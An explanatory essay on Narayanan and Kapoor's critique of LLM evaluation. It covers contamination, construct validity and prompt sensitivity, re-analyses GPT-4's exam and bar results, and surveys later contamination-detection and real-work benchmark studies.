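# "Evaluating LLMs is a minefield": Narayanan and Kapoor's warnings about claims made for language models

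## The 2023 talk and the three problems it named

"Evaluating LLMs is a minefield" is a talk that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, gave in the autumn of 2023. It is about testing large language models (LLMs), programs trained on a very large body of text to continue any text a user gives them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, run on these models. In their slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the usual tests of chatbots do not support many of the claims people base on them, and they named three problems. The wording of a question can change a model's answer (prompt sensitivity). A test may not measure the ability or trait its designers wanted to measure (construct validity). The test questions may also have been in the model's training data (contamination).

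At the time, Narayanan and Kapoor were writing a newsletter, AI Snake Oil, and a book of the same name. Kapoor told Town Topics (2023), a Princeton newspaper, that the newsletter let them "dissect false or misleading claims about AI in real time". In September 2025 they renamed it AI as Normal Technology, which now also appears on the older essays. According to the newsletter's *About us* page, Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Kapoor worked on his doctorate after a period at Facebook.

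The talk was part of the launch of Princeton Language and Intelligence, a university initiative to study large AI models, use them in research and examine their social effects. The Daily Princetonian (2023) reported that the launch took place on 26 September 2023 and that the initiative would soon have a $10 million computing budget. The university's notice of the event, *AI@Princeton* (2023), listed short talks by more than a dozen faculty members, with "Societal Impacts of AI" as one of the themes. The slides are dated 4 October, the day Narayanan and Kapoor released an annotated version.

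The talk was short, and most of the support for it is in essays that Narayanan and Kapoor had already published. AI Snake Oil's *AI evaluation* page gives their dates. On 20 March 2023, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* examined OpenAI's announcement that its new model GPT-4 had done very well on the bar exam and other tests meant for people. On 19 July, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* discussed a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou that many readers took as proof that the model had got worse. On 18 August, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* discussed a paper by Motoki, Neto and Rodrigues on the chatbot's political leanings.

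### The terms

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in the July essay that for the largest models this takes months and is so expensive that developers never repeat it. They called the resulting model "just a fancy autocomplete", and it does not converse. Fine-tuning, the second stage, is much cheaper, and developers repeat it regularly. It gives the model its conversational manner and discourages outputs that the company does not want.

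A language model's main pre-training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the cutoff was September 2021. The date matters to anyone who sets a test, because a question that first appeared after it is unlikely to be in the training data, while any older question might be.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from behavior. A capability is something a model can do when a user types in a suitable prompt, and behavior is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They say that capabilities come from pre-training and that fine-tuning can bring them out or suppress them. After an update, a chatbot may therefore stop doing something that it would still do for a user who asked in another way. The distinction is awkward to apply because a tester sees only behavior. A run of bad answers may mean that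 the model lacks the capability or that nobody has yet found the right prompt.

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers caused by a change in how the question is asked. A waiter who asks "Was everything all right?" hears yes from nearly every table. If he asks what the kitchen should change about the soup, half the tables mention the salt, though the diners' opinion of the soup hasn't changed. With chatbots, the change can be as slight as asking a multiple-choice question instead of an open one. Another common change is telling the model to write out its steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting.

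Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait people say it measures. Suppose a bakery hires by asking applicants to recite a sponge cake recipe. This may work fairly well for people, since most who know the recipe by heart have baked the cake many times. But a voice recorder could also recite the recipe, and it can't bake. The same concern applies when a chatbot takes a professional exam, because a test that works for one kind of candidate can be worthless for another.

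Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A model can then score highly without revealing how capable it is, and changing a few names in the questions hardly helps. Testers fear memorization, in which a model reproduces material from its training data and they mistake the result for reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor treat memorization as a matter of degree. Even when a particular exam question is absent from the training data, the data are so large that they contain many similar ones. The model can therefore manage with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs, so a good answer is not secure proof of a capability either.

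### What the authors left out

When Narayanan and Kapoor released the slides, in the post *Evaluating LLMs is a minefield*, they wrote that current methods of evaluating LLMs work badly "especially for questions about their societal impact", and that there are no quick fixes. They were not arguing against all testing, however. Companies that build models and developers choosing one for a product face somewhat different difficulties, and for these difficulties Narayanan and Kapoor recommended frameworks such as HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), by Percy Liang and others. HELM runs models through many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and rates them on accuracy, toxicity, calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its record of being right) and other measures.

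The division is reasonable. A buyer can give two models the same tasks and pick the better one, even if the scores mean little in themselves. Whether chatbots will take work from lawyers or sway voters depends on what people ask them and do with the answers, and in 2023 outsiders knew almost nothing about either. Narayanan and Kapoor listed such questions in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, including how often people who asked for legal or financial advice got wrong answers. They answered each question with "We don't know." In the talk, they repeated the essay's demand that companies publish such data, and added that researchers could build their own collections of real conversations.

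But a comparison between models is also worthless if the benchmark's questions are in the training data, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had made about HELM in the March essay. HELM's creators had arranged with OpenAI to keep their test sets out of its training data, but anyone who put a copy of the questions online could accidentally undo that arrangement.

### Leakage, replication and closed models

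In the rest of the talk, Narayanan and Kapoor connected LLMs with an older problem in science. Researchers in many fields make predictions with machine learning, which includes LLMs, and use the accuracy of those predictions as evidence for scientific claims. According to the slides, systematic reviews in over a dozen fields have found large fractions of these studies to be faulty. The count comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), which collects 22 reviews from 17 fields. Together the reviews found errors in 294 papers, with leakage in every field. Leakage, which is roughly the same problem as contamination in LLMs, means that a flaw in how researchers collected or prepared their data gives the model information it would not have in real use, which usually inflates its score. In one study, for example, the inputs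 to a model for predicting high blood pressure included whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure.

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked the research on civil war prediction themselves. Political scientists had come to believe that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a statistical method several decades old. Four papers in leading journals compared the two and favored the complex models, but all four suffered from leakage. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together, so traces of the test data got into the training. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

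It is harder to say how common such errors are. By May 2024 Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain, covered 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies. The share of faulty work ranges from 156 of 171 papers in a review of legal research to 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging. Reviewers probably also look hardest where they already suspect errors. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, and Narayanan admits to several such errors in his own work. They add that an error of this kind shows that the evidence for a claim falls short but does not prove the claim wrong.

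Their example of the harm that can follow was a model that predicts whether psychology findings will replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study would give the same result. Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi had trained it on the text of 388 papers whose findings other researchers had already tried to replicate, then applied it to more than 14,000 other papers. Narayanan and Kapoor joined a critical letter led by the Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). They summarized its objections in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*: 388 papers is a tiny sample, the 14,000 came from very different journals and subfields, and authors could learn to write in whatever style earns a good score. In the talk they argued that LLMs should not evaluate grant proposals,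 because the models judge a text by its style and not its scientific content.

That answer goes further than the evidence supports. The model in dispute combined older techniques that work from word statistics, and was not an LLM. The finding about style comes from *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023), which rebuilt the model and compared its predictions with 220 features of language. Seventy-five of the features correlated with the predictions, but only five did after correction for the number of comparisons. The number of nouns in a paper correlated with the predictions at 0.29, and the study's sample size, which does bear on whether a finding will replicate, correlated at 0.46. Style seems to play some part, then, but the figures do not show that content plays none. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also found 37 duplicates among the 388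 entries, a well-known source of leakage, but after they cleaned the data and retuned the model, its accuracy was 70 percent, against 68 percent in the original paper.

Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) answered their critics in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reply avoided the substance of the criticism. The skeptics have some further support on the practical question from *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, which describes three AI systems built on quite different methods. The systems' output agreed modestly well with the spread of human experts' judgments, but none of them could tell claims that replicate from claims that do not, although the researchers had only a limited number of replications to check against.

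The talk's remaining complaint was about closed models, which a company runs on its own computers and lets others use only on its terms. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published on 22 March 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that OpenAI had announced on a Monday that it would withdraw Codex, its code-writing model, by that Thursday. They had found 96 computer-science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex for a limited time. It kept fixed versions of its newer models, called snapshots, for only three months. A researcher who tries to repeat an experiment on a newer model and gets a different result cannot tell whether the original paper was wrong or the model has changed.

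Their remedy was open models such as BLOOM, which researchers can keep and run themselves. They therefore opposed proposals to let only licensed companies build the most advanced AI. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* says this policy would benefit only incumbents. The European Open Source AI Index has since made the same complaint about the retirement of Claude Opus 3, a closed model from Anthropic, at a time when many researchers use closed models to grade other models' output.

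Secrecy about training data is a further obstacle. Kapoor and Narayanan could find the errors in the civil-war studies because they had the data and the code. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of whether it included a particular exam question.

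## Had GPT-4 seen the exam questions before?

The clearest sign came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and keeps the problems and contestants' solutions online. In March 2023, Horace He, a software engineer, tested GPT-4 on some of the site's easiest problems. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. GPT-4's training cutoff, September 2021, falls between the two groups.

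If dates made no difference and GPT-4 would have solved ten of the twenty problems anyway, the chance that all ten would be in the older group is 1 in 184,756, so luck is not a serious explanation. But the calculation does not rule out that the recent problems were harder. People decide which Codeforces problems count as easy, and their standards may have changed over the years.

In their March essay for AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor described their own test of GPT-4 on easy problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. A gradual rise in difficulty is unlikely to have caused such a break within a single week, in the same month as the training cutoff. Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how many problems they tried. When they entered the title of a problem, GPT-4 replied with a link to the problem's contest,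 though the round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the link must have come from its training data. The link doesn't show that GPT-4 remembered how to solve the problem.

### A larger test

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, examined the question of difficulty using 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They ran GPT-4's programs against each problem's test cases and recorded the share that passed. They fitted a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Their factors were the problem's difficulty rating, its date (before or after the cutoff), and how often public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, mentioned it by name or number.

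The GitHub count is a clever test for memorization. If GPT-4 had memorized solutions, it should do better on an old problem that many people had copied than on an equally difficult one that few had. The number of copies should make no difference for problems newer than the training cutoff.

The results fit this prediction. Before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count went with a 4.5 percent increase in the odds that GPT-4's program passed a test case. After the cutoff, there was no increase. The odds ratio was 1.000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.986 to 1.014, well below the earlier ratio of 1.045. GPT-4's pass rate was lower on harder problems in both periods. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, the corresponding increase in the odds before the cutoff was 47.8 percent, and GPT-4 solved none of the 70 or so puzzles published later.

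The Codeforces effect is small. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with a hundred times as many mentions had only about 22 percent better odds, a much smaller difference than ten successes against none. This may be because the regression compares old problems with each other, and GPT-4 could have seen all of them at least once. In another test, Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a problem's title, and it did no better on the widely copied problems. They also accept that some factor they did not measure could explain the pattern. Together with the break in September 2021, their results make it very likely that GPT-4 had memorized part of Codeforces, but they do not show how much of its success on old problems came from memory.

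None of this affects the Codeforces score that OpenAI published, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that score came from ten recent contests, and GPT-4's rating was below the 5th percentile of human contestants. The worry was that if GPT-4 did so much better on old programming problems than on new ones, memory might also have helped it on other exams, such as the bar exam or the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

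### OpenAI's check for contamination

OpenAI had looked for exam questions in the pre-training data. It removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the data, picked three random 50-character stretches from each question, and searched the data for them. It flagged any question with at least one match. The company then recalculated each exam score without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

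Narayanan and Kapoor called this method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers. They recommended embedding distances, which compare texts by numerical representations of their meaning. A tester would still have to decide how similar is too similar, and Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that this has no objective answer.

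Their claim about names and numbers is too strong. The check misses a question only if all three stretches include a changed character. In a 600-character question, a 50-character stretch can start in 551 places, and 50 of those stretches include any given character near the middle. If one such character differs, a random stretch has a 50/551, or about 9 percent, chance of including it, and the chance that all three do is about 0.07 percent. Replacing "Maria" with "Helen" once, which changes five characters in a row, raises this only to 0.09 percent.

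The check misses questions much more often when they contain more changes. With one altered character in every 100, about half of all stretches include a change, and the check misses the question 12.5 percent of the time. With one in every 50 or fewer, it always misses the question. It is also more likely to miss short questions. A single change in the middle of a 150-character question goes undetected about 12 percent of the time. The criticism therefore holds for paraphrases and for questions with many altered figures, but the check would almost certainly catch a long case history in which only the patient's name had been changed.

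The check has other weaknesses, some of which OpenAI listed itself. It searched only for the questions, so it would miss a solution posted without the question. OpenAI did not check the much smaller fine-tuning data. The method can also flag questions that the model had never seen. For the written parts of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, OpenAI used the 2022 questions, which are newer than the training cutoff. The check still flagged all three essay questions in English Literature, probably because such questions quote published books or repeat standard instructions, although GPT-4's training did include a little material from after the cutoff.

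The scores changed little once OpenAI left out the flagged questions. These are the results for the version of GPT-4 that could not see images:

| Exam | Questions flagged | Score on the full exam | Score estimated from unflagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT | 39% | 161 | 167 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 157 | 161 |
| SAT Math | 7% | 700 | 690 |
| AP World History | 47% | 5 | 4 |

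OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect. The table shows that dropping the flagged questions would not have changed its headline results much, and that GPT-4's LSAT score would have been higher without them. But this compares results on different questions, so it can't show how GPT-4 would have done on the same questions if it had never seen them. On the LSAT's multiple-choice section, GPT-4 got 64 percent of the flagged questions right and 84 percent of the others. Having seen a question before is unlikely to make it harder, so the flagged ones were probably harder to begin with, and this could hide some benefit from memorization. In AP English Literature, GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions, with 76 percent right against 60 percent, but only ten questions there were unflagged.

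Outside collaborators at the legal technology company Casetext and at Stanford's CodeX center ran the bar exam for OpenAI, and the contamination check flagged nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor inferred from the collaborators' involvement that the exam was probably new. Their contamination objection is therefore weakest for the result that drew the most attention, GPT-4's reported place in the top tenth of candidates. They conceded this only in a footnote, and a copying error left the footnotes out of the version of the essay that AI Snake Oil sent to subscribers.

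### Exams newer than the training data

Narayanan and Kapoor did not know of a clean way to separate questions by date outside programming, so they could not repeat the Codeforces test on other exams. Other researchers soon found exams that allowed a similar test.

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) introduced JEEBench, a benchmark of 515 mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the 2016 to 2023 entrance exams for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The 2023 exam appeared on 4 June, long after GPT-4's cutoff, and contained 65 questions without images. GPT-4 wrote out its steps, answered each question eight times and gave the most common answer. It scored 0.338 out of 1 on the 2023 questions and 0.396 on the rest.

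Arora and colleagues point out that some of the earlier exams were easier. Chance alone could also easily produce the gap of 0.058, which is only about one standard error with 65 questions. On the other hand, the older group includes the 2022 exam, which GPT-4 is also unlikely to have seen, and this may understate the gap. Still, the gap is far smaller than GPT-4's drop on Codeforces. A web search and a test of whether GPT-4 could complete the questions from their opening words indicated contamination of about 6 percent. Most of GPT-4's modest score on this exam seems to come from working the problems out.

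The Polish medical board exams, which doctors take to qualify as specialists, give a larger sample. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024) tested three OpenAI models on exams in 57 specialties. Each exam has 120 questions with five possible answers, and the pass mark is 60 percent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 184 of the 297 exams, or 62 percent. Its training data ran to September 2021, before the Polish Supreme Medical Chamber published the exams on 3 April 2023.

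This is good evidence against word-for-word memorization, though doctors had sat these exams from 2018 to 2020 and, as Pokrywka and colleagues note, may have discussed the questions online before the official release. Such discussions seem unlikely to have covered enough questions, in enough specialties, to explain 184 passes. GPT-3.5, an older model with the same cutoff, passed none. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 passed 222, but its training data ran to December 2023, so part of its improvement could come from having seen the exams.

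*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) offers a more direct test of memory for the American medical licensing exam. The researchers used official practice questions bought from the exam's administrator, which keeps them behind a paywall. GPT-4 got about 87 percent right, and the pass mark is around 60 percent. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft and the other at OpenAI.

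Nori and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to produce near-exact copies of questions and measured how closely the output matched the originals. With SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4 reproduced 17 percent of the questions with 99 percent overlap. It did not reach 50 percent overlap on any of the medical questions. They stress that the method can detect memorized text but can't rule out that a model has seen a text. They think it unlikely that the medical questions were in the training data. The paywall makes this more believable, though anyone who had bought the questions could have copied them onto the web.

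GPT-4 got 70 to 80 percent right on the study's questions that referred to a picture, although it received only the text. It may have memorized the answers, or it may have worked them out from the rest of the question. In one example, the text describes ten years of heartburn after late or spicy meals, which is enough to choose the right answer without the photograph. In a note later added to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the paywall made memorization less likely, and criticized the study instead for not testing GPT-4 in real medical work.

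### Newer models

A test like this is harder to trust with newer models, because developers now do much more training after pre-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers to a problem and is trained to strengthen whatever produced the correct ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately fine-tuned small open models on benchmark questions, trained them on other problems with reinforcement learning, and tried ten methods of detecting the contamination.

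Many such methods depend on the model's confidence, because a model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. One of the simplest methods was given two questions, one that the model had trained on and one that it hadn't. It identified the trained-on question about 75 percent of the time before reinforcement learning and 61 percent afterwards, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best method fell from 89 to 80 percent. Reinforcement learning had made the model more confident about everything, which narrowed the difference between questions it had seen and questions it hadn't. Wang and colleagues traced most of the effect to clipping, a common technique that limits how far a single training step can change the model. When they removed clipping, the simple method lost only about 2 percentage points instead of 14.

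The contaminated model kept most of its advantage. Wang and colleagues put the remaining gain at 7.14 points, but they compared the model with a clean one that had received no reinforcement learning. Their figures show a gain of about 5 points over a clean model with the same further training. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on benchmark questions with worked solutions after the models had already learned to reason at length. One model's average score rose from 48 to 60 percent, and almost all the detection methods did little better than guessing.

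*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, a 2026 study, added test questions to the pre-training data of small models and then continued pre-training on clean data. The advantage this gave the models disappeared as pre-training went on, but it returned after later training for mathematics or programming, usually as a gap of more than 2 percentage points. A developer who finds no benefit from contamination at the end of pre-training could therefore be wrong about the finished model. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, in which the effects may be larger or smaller.

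Dates remain useful because a tester can compare old questions with new ones without access to the model's training data. *LiveMedBench* (2026) did this with medical cases and found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their training cutoff than on the full set. The largest drop was only 3.99 percent, and some of it may reflect outdated medical knowledge. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found larger differences on forecasting questions. Models were more accurate when the outcome was known before their cutoff, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet. A model can get the answer to a forecasting question from an ordinary news report, without having seen the question. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth when only the 94 questions new to every model were counted, although a ranking based on fewer questions is also less reliable.

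Another approach is to alter the tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) compares results on 89 programming tasks with results on versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. The Chinese model Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Both still solved most of the altered tasks, so they were not simply repeating memorized solutions, and the changes may have made some tasks harder. The paper has clearer evidence from models that had only been through pre-training, which reproduced complete benchmark questions and their reference answers when neither was in the prompt.

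## What a passed bar or medical exam shows about professional work

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. The company put this "around the top 10%" of test takers. GPT-4 got 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 out of 200 on the written work.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its percentile figure. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito had given GPT-4 the exam with two colleagues from Casetext. Their draft paper was about the score, but they wrote in a footnote that GPT-4 would be near the 90th percentile according to a chart from a recent exam.

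### The top tenth of which candidates?

GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 falls at about the 90th percentile on a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected that most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeaters. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and about 282 on a July chart, where GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile.

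About 23 percent of July candidates nationally are repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among people taking the exam for the first time. Their full scores are not public, so he assumed the scores follow a normal curve, which is defined by its mean and its standard deviation, a measure of spread. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled that to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam.

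He inferred the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. In his table, for example, about 31 percent of first-time candidates score below 270, which is 17.6 points below the mean. On a normal curve, 31 percent of scores fall more than half a standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is about 35 points. GPT-4's score is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, and about 62 percent of scores on the curve fall below it.

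To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, Martínez then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 candidates, 69 remained, and GPT-4 outscored 31 of them, or 45 percent. His results section gives this figure, but his abstract gives 48 percent. The same calculation with a score of 300 gives 48 percent, so the abstract probably uses a rounded score.

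| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile for written work is the least secure of these estimates. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, which assumes that nobody could make up for weak essays with good multiple-choice answers. He admits this is implausible. If the two halves of the exam correlate at 0.7, for instance, GPT-4's written work falls at about the 20th percentile of those who passed on his curves.

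Katz and Bommarito told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that they stood by the 90th percentile despite the re-evaluation. They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used exam results from before the pandemic. They said anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less since then. Neither reason addresses the point about repeaters. On the July chart, a candidate needs about 320 to reach the 90th percentile, 22 points more than GPT-4 got. To gain all those points on the written work, GPT-4 would have had to do better there than on the multiple-choice questions. Martínez's July figure is the better estimate.

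He also doubted the written score. The graders were lawyers among the paper's own authors, with no reported training in marking bar exams and no official marking scheme. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose scores are unknown, and at first they did not grade blind. Independent lawyers later marked blinded samples and gave the same scores or higher ones, though presumably also without a marking scheme. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* considers the case where the written score is nine points too high. GPT-4's written work would then fall to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates, but its total would be 289, still a comfortable pass and close to the average for that group.

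Martínez did confirm the multiple-choice result. When he repeated the test, GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of the questions right, against 75.7 percent in the original. But the score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent when he wrote only "Please answer the following question", and 79.5 percent when he added detailed instructions and sample questions with explained answers. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates, so even a correct percentile applies only to a model used with a particular prompt.

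### Why the right percentile would not settle much

In their March essay for AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected that exams for people lack construct validity when a chatbot takes them, a point they credited to the linguist Emily Bender. They did not dispute the percentile, and their objection would stand even if GPT-4 had beaten nine candidates out of ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that any two bar exam questions are in a sense more alike than either is to a lawyer's actual tasks. Training on old questions may therefore help a model answer new ones without making it more useful for legal work, and this concern remains even if the exam is newly written.

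They also argued that professional exams, especially the bar exam, give too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little to practical skills. A lawyer's job is not "to answer bar exam questions all day". When a court issues a new decision, a lawyer has to work out what it means for a client, and a model may have had little relevant training data. Similarly, a medical exam question gives the candidate the history that matters, but in a clinic someone first has to get it from the patient.

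GPT-4's results give this some support. It scored at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on multiple choice and the 42nd on written work, which Martínez considers closer to what lawyers do. He adds that even for people, a very high bar score is a poor guide to professional ability, because candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark and the exam does not test the law of any particular state.

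The claim that models rely on shallower reasoning needs separate evidence, and in 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor had little. They cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had changed details of a business-school question in a way that would not fool a person. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered the changed version incorrectly. A reader commented on the essay that GPT-4 had answered Mitchell's version correctly every time in a brief test.

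Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, collected stronger evidence. On one science benchmark, GPT-4 answered 65 percent of the published physics questions correctly but only 26 percent of newly generated ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, human experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest. The models scored about the same on both, which suggests that they used a different method from people, though not necessarily a worse one.

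### Is "almost nothing" too strong?

Narayanan and Kapoor stated their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. The subtitle of their March essay calls human benchmarks "meaningless for bots", while the essay itself says that the results tell us "very little". Their October slides say "almost nothing". The slides also say that, in people, the exams measure abilities that carry over to real situations, which gives the bar exam more credit than the essay did.

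The premises support the claim that exam results show "very little" about how much of a professional's work GPT-4 could do, but not that they show "almost nothing" in general. Knowing the law is part of being a lawyer, and someone who wants to ask a chatbot about the rules of evidence has reason to care whether it can answer exam questions about them. Exams also showed real differences between models. Martínez estimates that GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time bar candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd. The Polish medical exams separated the same two models just as sharply. A gap that large probably matters to some people who use the models at work.

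Katz and his colleagues came close to defending the exam when they wrote that its results "highlight the floor, not the ceiling, of future application". This has held up well as a prediction that later models would be more useful. But an exam score is a floor for GPT-4's legal work only if the ability to pass carries over to that work, which is the point in dispute.

Mathematics is the best case for taking test scores seriously. In early 2025, Fodor doubted that FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and very hard problems, measured real mathematical competence, since models might be guessing the numerical answers by "complex but superficial heuristics". In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form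 in 30 hours. A rise in test scores had come before a rise in real ability. But a mathematician's work is much closer to a mathematics test than a lawyer's is to the bar exam, because a mathematician usually has the whole problem in writing, while a lawyer may need facts that the client forgot to mention.

### Tests on real work

In the March essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that a model should at least be compared with professionals who have internet access, as they do at work. They thought even this comparison addressed the wrong question. They wanted tests on real job tasks and, above all, studies of professionals using AI. They called two early studies, one on programming and one on writing, promising.

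Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that qualitative research should come first, because nobody yet knew what to count. For example, Microsoft had reported that 40 percent of the code submitted by users of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, came from the AI unchanged. But programmers already copy and paste a lot of routine code, and if that was the code Copilot was writing, the gain in productivity would be negligible.

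Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied professionals at a company that has built its work around AI. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. Across the company, staff produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Reading everything that their AI agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week. (An agent is a model that can use software and carry out a task in many steps.)

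Contracts and sales are better measures than lines of code, but the company was studying its own staff and product. The study also wasn't a controlled trial, so employees may have adopted a tool just when their work suited it, or when they were improving for other reasons. Giving the tools to some people at random could separate these effects from the effect of the tools. The finding about reading time is the kind of result Narayanan and Kapoor hoped to get from such studies, and nobody could have inferred it from an exam score.

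Researchers know more about what agents can do alone. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a benchmark from 240 freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Professionals had already completed each project, typically in 11.5 hours and for $200. Each agent got the same brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 1.7 percent. Some failures were crude, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

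The rate then rose quickly. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The increase came from the agents' working conditions as well as from better models. For the 15.8 percent result, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize the work before submission. That seems fair, since a freelancer would also have software and time to revise. But the score reflects the model and these conditions together, much as GPT-4's bar score depended partly on the prompt.

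The Center also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, compared with the human judges' 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture of the room from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice that the model is malformed.

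The Remote Labor Index provides little direct evidence about lawyers or doctors, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, which both professions do a great deal. Tax work is closer to law, and agents have done much worse at it. Surge AI's own benchmark, *DAYJOB*, has 50 professional tax assignments in which an agent must search a client's records and notice issues that the client may have missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 percent of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8 percent. A pass requires 95 percent on the marking scheme, which is a strict standard, but even a few errors in a tax return can be expensive.

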